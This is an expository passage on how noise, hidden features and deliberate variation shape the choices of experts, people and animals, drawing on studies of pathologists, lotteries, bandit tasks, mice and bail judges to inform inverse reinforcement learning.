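They prove that the distribution of paths determines the rewards, the temperatures and their shares if the environment is known, every state is reachable from every other and the paths are long enough. For $K$ rewards, $H$ temperatures and $|S|$ states, $2KH|S|-1$ steps are sufficient. With two rewards and two temperatures on a grid of 80 cells, that is 639 steps. Shorter paths may be enough, but in their simulations, ten-step paths were hard to assign to the right group even when the observer had many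 of them.

Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, using daily positions on a map with 7,893 cells. Four rewards and three temperatures scored best on their statistical criterion. Three rewards scored almost as well, but models with a single temperature scored much worse. Among other patterns, the rewards separated birds that flew southwest from birds that mostly stayed in the north. The theorem's sufficient length for this model is 189,431 steps, and the migrations averaged about 74, so the theorem does not guarantee these groups.

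Storks with higher temperatures took less direct paths but tended to be further ahead on the migration route, so their indirect paths may not mean that they were worse at navigating. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of 27 young storks in which the birds at the front circled more irregularly in rising air. The study's explanation was that the leaders were searching for lift, while the birds behind used the leaders' movements to find it. The model doesn't include weather or the positions of other birds, so some of what it treats as randomness may be a response to air currents that the storks could feel.

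## Evidence on why experts and other decision-makers vary

Giving an expert exactly the same case twice is the most direct way to distinguish the effects of hidden features from inconsistency. If the answer changes, a hidden feature of the case cannot be the reason.

### The same case twice

Repeated cases also show how much of the apparent randomness comes from each source. Let $P$ be the probability that an expert chooses A in a particular case, with every fact about the case held fixed, and let $p$ be the average of $P$ over all cases that look identical in the record. An expert who decides each case twice, independently, gives different answers with average probability $\mathbb{E}[2P(1-P)]$. The variation in the record splits into two parts,

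$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] + \mathrm{Var}(P),$$

where the first is variation within the expert and the second is variation between cases. Dividing the share of changed answers by $2p(1-p)$ therefore gives the fraction of the variation that comes from within the expert.

For the doctors who gave treatment A to a quarter of their patients, $2p(1-p)$ is 37.5%. If they saw every complete chart twice, including blood pressure, and never changed their minds, the fraction would be zero. If they changed their minds about 7.5% of charts, it would be 7.5/37.5, or one fifth. An expert who recognises a case may repeat the first answer, which makes the measured fraction too small, so researchers disguise the repeats or space them far apart.

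Pathologists who examine lung tumours estimate the share of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, and doctors use the estimate to decide whether a patient should receive certain drugs. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, had pathologists score 15 cases on one day and the same cases under different labels on the next. Across 4,441 pairs of readings, 4.1% fell on different sides of the 1% cutoff and 8.6% on different sides of the 50% cutoff. About 45% of readings were above the higher cutoff, so $2p(1-p)$ is about 49.5%, and inconsistency accounts for about 17% of the variation there. (Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is one minus this fraction when the shares are the same on both days. The study reports a kappa of 0.83.)

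The readings were part of a training course, so some pathologists may have changed their scores because they were still learning. But learning to be stricter or more lenient would have moved most scores in the same direction, whereas at the 50% cutoff 171 moved up and 207 moved down. The organisers had picked many cases close to the cutoffs, which made changes more likely, but the pathologists had only a day to forget their first answers, which made changes less likely. The company that ran the course also employed most of the researchers.

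*Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes a study in which pathologists were less likely to remember their earlier readings. Pathologists from ten US states read the same glass slides of skin samples twice, at least eight months apart. The 240 cases were divided into sets of 48. Elmore and colleagues (2017) reported the main results in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading about 83% of the time for the most serious of five classes, but only about 35% of the time for the second class, which includes moderately abnormal moles.

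Missing facts about the patient can't explain these changes, because the slide was the same. The figures don't apply directly to a doctor at the bedside, who has much more information than one slide. But they show that an expert's inconsistency depends heavily on the kind of case, so a single temperature is unlikely to be right for all of an expert's decisions.

### Varying on purpose

A changed answer can be deliberate rather than a mistake. To look for deliberate changes, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, told people in advance that they would face the same question several times in a row.

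Eighty students chose between pairs of lotteries whose payouts depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, the questions were repeated at long intervals, without warning. In a later part, the students answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row. They were paid for only one randomly selected round from the two parts, so they could not build a portfolio of lotteries.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row. A change of mood or taste could explain the first figure but is a poor explanation of the second, since moods rarely change back and forth within seconds. The students also don't seem to have been thinking the question through again and reaching a new conclusion. On hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, the median response took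 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, which is about the time it takes to move the mouse.

In the first part, 29% of the students also paid at least once to randomise, giving up one token, worth five cents, to have a computer flip a coin between the lotteries. Of the 52 students who had varied their answers in a row and whom two coders classified the same way, 41 said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had done so deliberately. None of them called it a mistake, and most of those who gave a reason mentioned hedging or diversification.

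Someone who maximises expected utility gains nothing by hedging, because a coin flip between two options is worth the average of the two, which is never more than the better one. But hedging can make sense for someone who is unsure how to value the options. Suppose one lottery is worth 50 by one way of valuing risk and 38 by another, and a second lottery is worth 40 and 48 by the same two methods. A cautious person who counts only the lower figure values the lotteries at 38 and 40. A coin flip between them is worth roughly 45 by the first method and 43 by the second, so this person values the flip at roughly 43 and prefers it to either lottery.

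The pattern of variation does not fit a softmax rule based on expected payouts, which makes choices more random when the payouts are closer. One question offered a sure 17 tokens or an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected payouts differ by half a token, yet just 6% of students varied their answers when the repeats were far apart. On a hard question with a difference of 7.25 tokens, 39% did. Estimating each student's attitude to risk and using expected utility instead did not remove the mismatch. Students seem to have varied their answers when the options were hard to compare, not just when little was at stake.

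Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out a new private shock each time a question was repeated, even seconds later. Such shocks do not explain as easily why some students paid to flip a coin, since a student whose shock made one lottery better at that moment should take it and keep the token. But fewer than a third of the students ever paid for the coin, and people can invent reasons for their choices afterwards. The evidence that students varied their choices deliberately is therefore strong for some and only suggestive for the rest.

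Some students still gave different answers to consecutive repeats of the same question when the stakes were ten times as high. They included 13 of 26 who answered lottery questions, 16 of 47 who chose between earlier and later payments, and 24 of 57 who chose how to divide money among themselves and two others. This result may not extend to experts, because a student who hedges reduces their own risk, whereas a doctor who gives A to one patient and B to the next does not hedge for either of them.

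### Exploration and the details a model leaves out

People may also vary their choices to learn more about the options. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) asked whether this kind of variation is random or depends on details of the situation that the researchers' model leaves out.

Wang and Wilson analysed 65 people who played games with two slot machines. In each game, the player saw some payouts by making four instructed choices, and then had either one or six free choices. Trying the apparently worse machine is more useful with six choices left than with one, because the player can act on what they learn. Without telling the players, they repeated each set of four payouts in another game several minutes later, for an average of about 65 repeated pairs per player.

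If players had varied purely at random, their first free choices in the two games would have differed with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of picking the machine with the lower average in that situation. If they had responded only to the payouts, the choices would never have differed. The actual rate was between these two predictions in every condition.

To measure the two sources, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which the player picks the machine on the right if

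$$\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n_{\text{det}} + n_{\text{ran}} > 0.$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference in average payout, $\Delta I$ is the difference in how much the player would learn, $A$ is the value of learning, and $b$ is a preference for one side. The term $n_{\text{det}}$ stands for anything else about the payouts that affects the choice, such as their order, and is the same in both copies of a game. In IRL terms, it is a feature that the player uses and the model omits. The term $n_{\text{ran}}$ is new each time.

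This omitted part accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. The estimate is probably low, because when Wang and Wilson tested the method on simulated players, it underestimated the size of $n_{\text{det}}$ by about 32%. A rough correction for this raises the share to about a quarter. The rest may not be truly random either, since it includes everything that differed between the two games, such as where the player was looking or what had happened in the game before.

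Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for structure that the traditional model might have missed by fitting neural networks to more than 1.27 million trials of the same task by 1,392 people. The networks predicted choices better than the traditional model did, but choices were still harder to predict when people had more turns left. Luo and colleagues conclude that exploration is substantially random. This is good evidence that the extra variation doesn't come merely from using too simple a model. But a network can find patterns only in its inputs, so a player's attention or mood could still be responsible.

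### Noise in the reasoning

The softmax rule, read as a model of mistakes, assumes that the agent values the options correctly but sometimes picks the wrong one. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, found that most of the errors in their task arose before the choice, while people were weighing the evidence.

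Participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three per second, and had to judge which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single pattern was weak evidence. An ideal observer would add up the evidence from all the patterns and choose the deck with the highest total. People could fall short because they misperceived the tilts, combined the evidence imprecisely, or didn't choose the deck that their combined evidence favoured.

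Noise in the final choice stays the same size however many patterns a person has seen, whereas noise in perceiving or combining the patterns builds up with each one. The variance of people's errors rose almost in proportion to the number of patterns, which rules out the final choice as the main cause. Perception alone could explain the errors only if people could not distinguish tilts less than about 19 degrees apart. But in a second experiment, where people judged only the last pattern in some trials, they could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart.

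When Drugowitsch and colleagues allowed for all three sources of variability at once, imprecise reasoning accounted for 89% of it in the first experiment and 96% in the second. The final choice, to which the softmax rule assigns all the error, accounted for about 5% and 3%.

If each piece of evidence adds equal and independent noise, the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so it is twice as large after 16 patterns as after 4. An observer who knows the evidence and fits a softmax rule to the 4-pattern trials would therefore need to double the temperature for the 16-pattern trials, even though the person's skill had not changed.

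Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, had objected to explanations of this kind because a person who consistently applies a wrong rule looks noisy to an observer who assumes the right one. *Noise in Cognition* likewise notes that deterministic calculations might explain the inefficiencies that Drugowitsch and colleagues measured.

Their third experiment tested this by secretly repeating each sequence. A wrong but consistent rule would give the same answer both times. Consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent patterns, accounted for 33% of the error with two decks and 37% with three. The rest changed from one showing to the next. Drugowitsch and colleagues found no sign that slowly drifting biases had produced these changes. The remaining variation may have unmeasured causes, but the patterns could not have caused it because they were the same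 both times.

The task was fast and gave people no time to reconsider, so the proportions may be quite different for a doctor who can reread a chart. But a doctor reading a chart also has to combine many uncertain signs, and could do that imprecisely without ever choosing the treatment they think is worse.

### Lapses that come in runs

Animals trained on a simple task sometimes get even easy trials wrong. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* that these lapses come in runs. The traditional explanation is instead that the animal ignores the stimulus with a fixed probability on each trial, independently of other trials.

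They analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, with water as the reward. In their model, the mouse is always in one of several hidden states. In state $k$ it chooses right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_k\cdot x}},$$

where $x$ lists the strength and side of the pattern, a constant for bias, the previous choice and the previous correct side. Each state has its own weights $w_k$, and after every trial the mouse may move to another state with a fixed probability. The old coin-flip account is a special case in which the chance of a lapse does not depend on the current state.

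Three states described most of the mice well. In the engaged state, the mouse followed the pattern closely, and in the two biased states it mostly favoured the left or the right. The median mouse spent 69% of its trials in the engaged state. A visit typically lasted 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in a biased one. Independent lapses on 20% of trials would come in runs averaging 1.25 trials. The mice switched state within 83% of the 2,017 sessions, each of which contained 90 trials, so different strategies on different days could not explain these runs.

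One mouse was right 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% of the time when biased. An observer who saw only the average would conclude that the mouse was moderately unreliable. Ashwood and colleagues show that independent lapses and lasting states can produce exactly the same curve relating the strength of the pattern to the choice, so distinguishing them requires the order of the trials. The same comparison separates independent shocks from a lasting hidden condition in patients, but here the hidden condition is in the decision-maker.

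Ashwood and colleagues tested the model on trials they had not used to fit it, because a model with more states is more flexible and a better fit to the same data would prove little. It predicted these trials better than the coin-flip account for all 37 mice, though its accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points higher on average. It also outperformed a model in which the mouse's strategy drifts gradually. Response times, which the model did not use, differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse.

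The pattern also appears in people, monkeys and rats. In a task about moving dots, a model with two or three states explained the choices of 24 of 27 people better than independent lapses did, although people paid attention to the dots in both of the usual states, which differed mainly in bias. According to *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, a two-state model reproduced the runs in monkeys' decisions, but a one-state model did not. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* found similar states in rats with two different models, so the states are less likely to be a by-product of one method.

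Interpreting the states is harder. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, modeled the chance of switching states as depending on recent events. Mice that had recently earned more rewards were more likely to become disengaged, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. If so, the water had become less valuable to them, and an observer would be wrong to attribute the resulting errors to a loss of skill.

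Even the biased states made some sense. In this version of the task, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, and the mice tended to become biased toward that side. When the pattern is too faint to see, always choosing the more common side is right 80% of the time.

*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* also argues that rats' lapses have a purpose. When the researchers changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses that involved that action changed. Simple inattention would not have such a selective effect. Exploration is compatible with lasting states, since an animal might explore for a while and then return to what it knows. Ashwood and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of the states they found.

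Limited memory can also look like irrationality to an observer. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates an agent that has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. With perfect memory, the agent goes straight there. With a 70% chance of forgetting at each step, it sometimes turns back to look again, and with no memory it guesses without looking at all. The agent plans well with the memory it has, but an observer who assumes perfect memory would think the detours unnecessary. The researchers could recover the forgetting rate from at most 100 steps, but it was the only unknown, since they already knew the environment, the reward and the way memory failed.

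### Experts against models of themselves

Repeated cases show how much of the variation comes from an expert's own inconsistency, but not whether the rest improves decisions. An expert might respond consistently to a patient's accent, for example, and treat patients worse as a result. To find out whether unrecorded influences help, researchers compare the expert's decisions with those of a model that has only the record. If the expert has useful private information, replacing the expert with the model should make the results worse.

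Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality questionnaires whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores to that psychologist's ratings. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models.

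The models may have done well because almost any sensible weighted sum does well, rather than because they had captured what was good in the psychologists' judgement. In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974) gave the scores random weights, keeping only the right signs, and still got an average correlation of 0.30, while equal weights gave 0.34. These results cast doubt on the usual explanation that the model applies the expert's own policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

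A model can also beat an expert whose departures from it contain useful information. Let $R$ be the correlation between the expert's ratings and the model's, $m$ the model's correlation with the truth, and $e$ the correlation between the truth and the expert's departures from the model. The expert's own correlation with the truth is then

$$R\,m + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;e,$$

and the model does better whenever

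$$e < m\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}}.$$

If $R$ were 0.8 in Goldberg's data, the departures would need a correlation of at least 0.10 with the truth for the expert to be as accurate as the model. The averages of 0.28 and 0.31 would imply a correlation of about 0.05, positive but too small to offset the noise that came with it. In such a case the best policy is to give the departures some weight, but less than the expert gives them.

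Goldberg's psychologists saw only the questionnaire scores, which the model also had. They could therefore add something only by combining the scores in a way that a weighted sum cannot express. The result is good evidence that the psychologists were inconsistent, but it doesn't show how a model would compare with a doctor who has also met the patient.

### When only some outcomes are visible

Judges and doctors are a better test because they do meet the people they decide about. But their decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released.

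Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Half are calm at the hearing and would miss trial 10% of the time, and half are agitated and would miss it 50% of the time. The judge releases only the calm ones. Because the data don't include demeanor, an algorithm trained on the released defendants would predict a 10% chance of missing trial for anyone with this record, so it might recommend releasing all 100. About 30 would then miss trial, compared with 5 under the judge.

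Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City. One of their tests avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done. It relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others although their cases are, on average, alike:

1. Take the defendants whom the lenient judges released. Everyone in this group has a known outcome.
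2. Have the algorithm jail those with the highest predicted risk, until the share released equals that of the stricter judges.
3. Compare the outcomes of those who remain free with the outcomes of the people whom the stricter judges released.

The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. In a wider simulation, which requires assumptions about jailed defendants, it cut crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

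Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's comparison by training a model to predict the judges' decisions. The model's predicted decisions were better than the judges' actual ones. They concluded that whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, added more noise than useful information.

The main objection is that judges may care about more than missed court dates. They may be reluctant to jail someone with a job or children, or they may worry more about violence. A judge could then look mistaken because the researchers left out part of the reward, which is also the central problem in IRL. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for those aims, but not for aims that nobody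 recorded.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compared an algorithm's predictions of heart attacks with emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test. Tests of patients with a low predicted risk rarely found a problem, though they should often have found one if the doctors had good private reasons for ordering them.

Decisions not to test are harder to judge, because untested patients have no test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that many untested patients with a high predicted risk later had serious heart problems or died. A doctor might have had a reason not to test such a patient, for instance that the patient was too frail for the treatment that would follow. The researchers therefore compared shifts whose staff tested more with shifts whose staff tested less, since patients do not choose which doctors are on duty. High-risk patients did better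 on shifts with more testing, which makes it unlikely that doctors were generally right to leave them untested.

These doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, so their errors were not simply random and would recur with similar patients. An observer who applied the softmax rule might mistake this overweighting for a real preference about whom to test.

### Useful information from a minority of experts

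An average over many experts can hide the fact that some of them have useful knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how accurate each judge's overrides were, including in cases where the judge had jailed the defendant.

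When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events. Even so, the difference in results matters for IRL, because if an observer pools all the judges and treats their departures as error, the inferred reward will leave out the best judges' information along with the other judges' noise.

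Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that does not require the expert to beat the algorithm:

1. Pair up patients whose records are almost identical.
2. Swap the doctors' decisions within randomly selected pairs, and repeat this many times.
3. Check whether the real decisions match the patients' outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped versions do.

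If the doctors know nothing beyond the record, swapping their decisions between patients with similar records should not systematically change accuracy. Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency department patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' admission decisions were noisier than a standard risk score and arguably less accurate overall, but they appeared to contain information about some patients that the score lacked.

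A swap test can mislead if being in hospital makes a patient more likely to receive the treatment that counts as the outcome, because the doctors' decisions will then match the outcomes partly by causing them. The test also needs a measure of success that everybody accepts. The intensive-care study that estimated how much information was missing from the record used no outcomes and assumed that the doctors had chosen well. A swap test on the same hospital stays could check that assumption if the record were detailed enough to find patients who really were alike.
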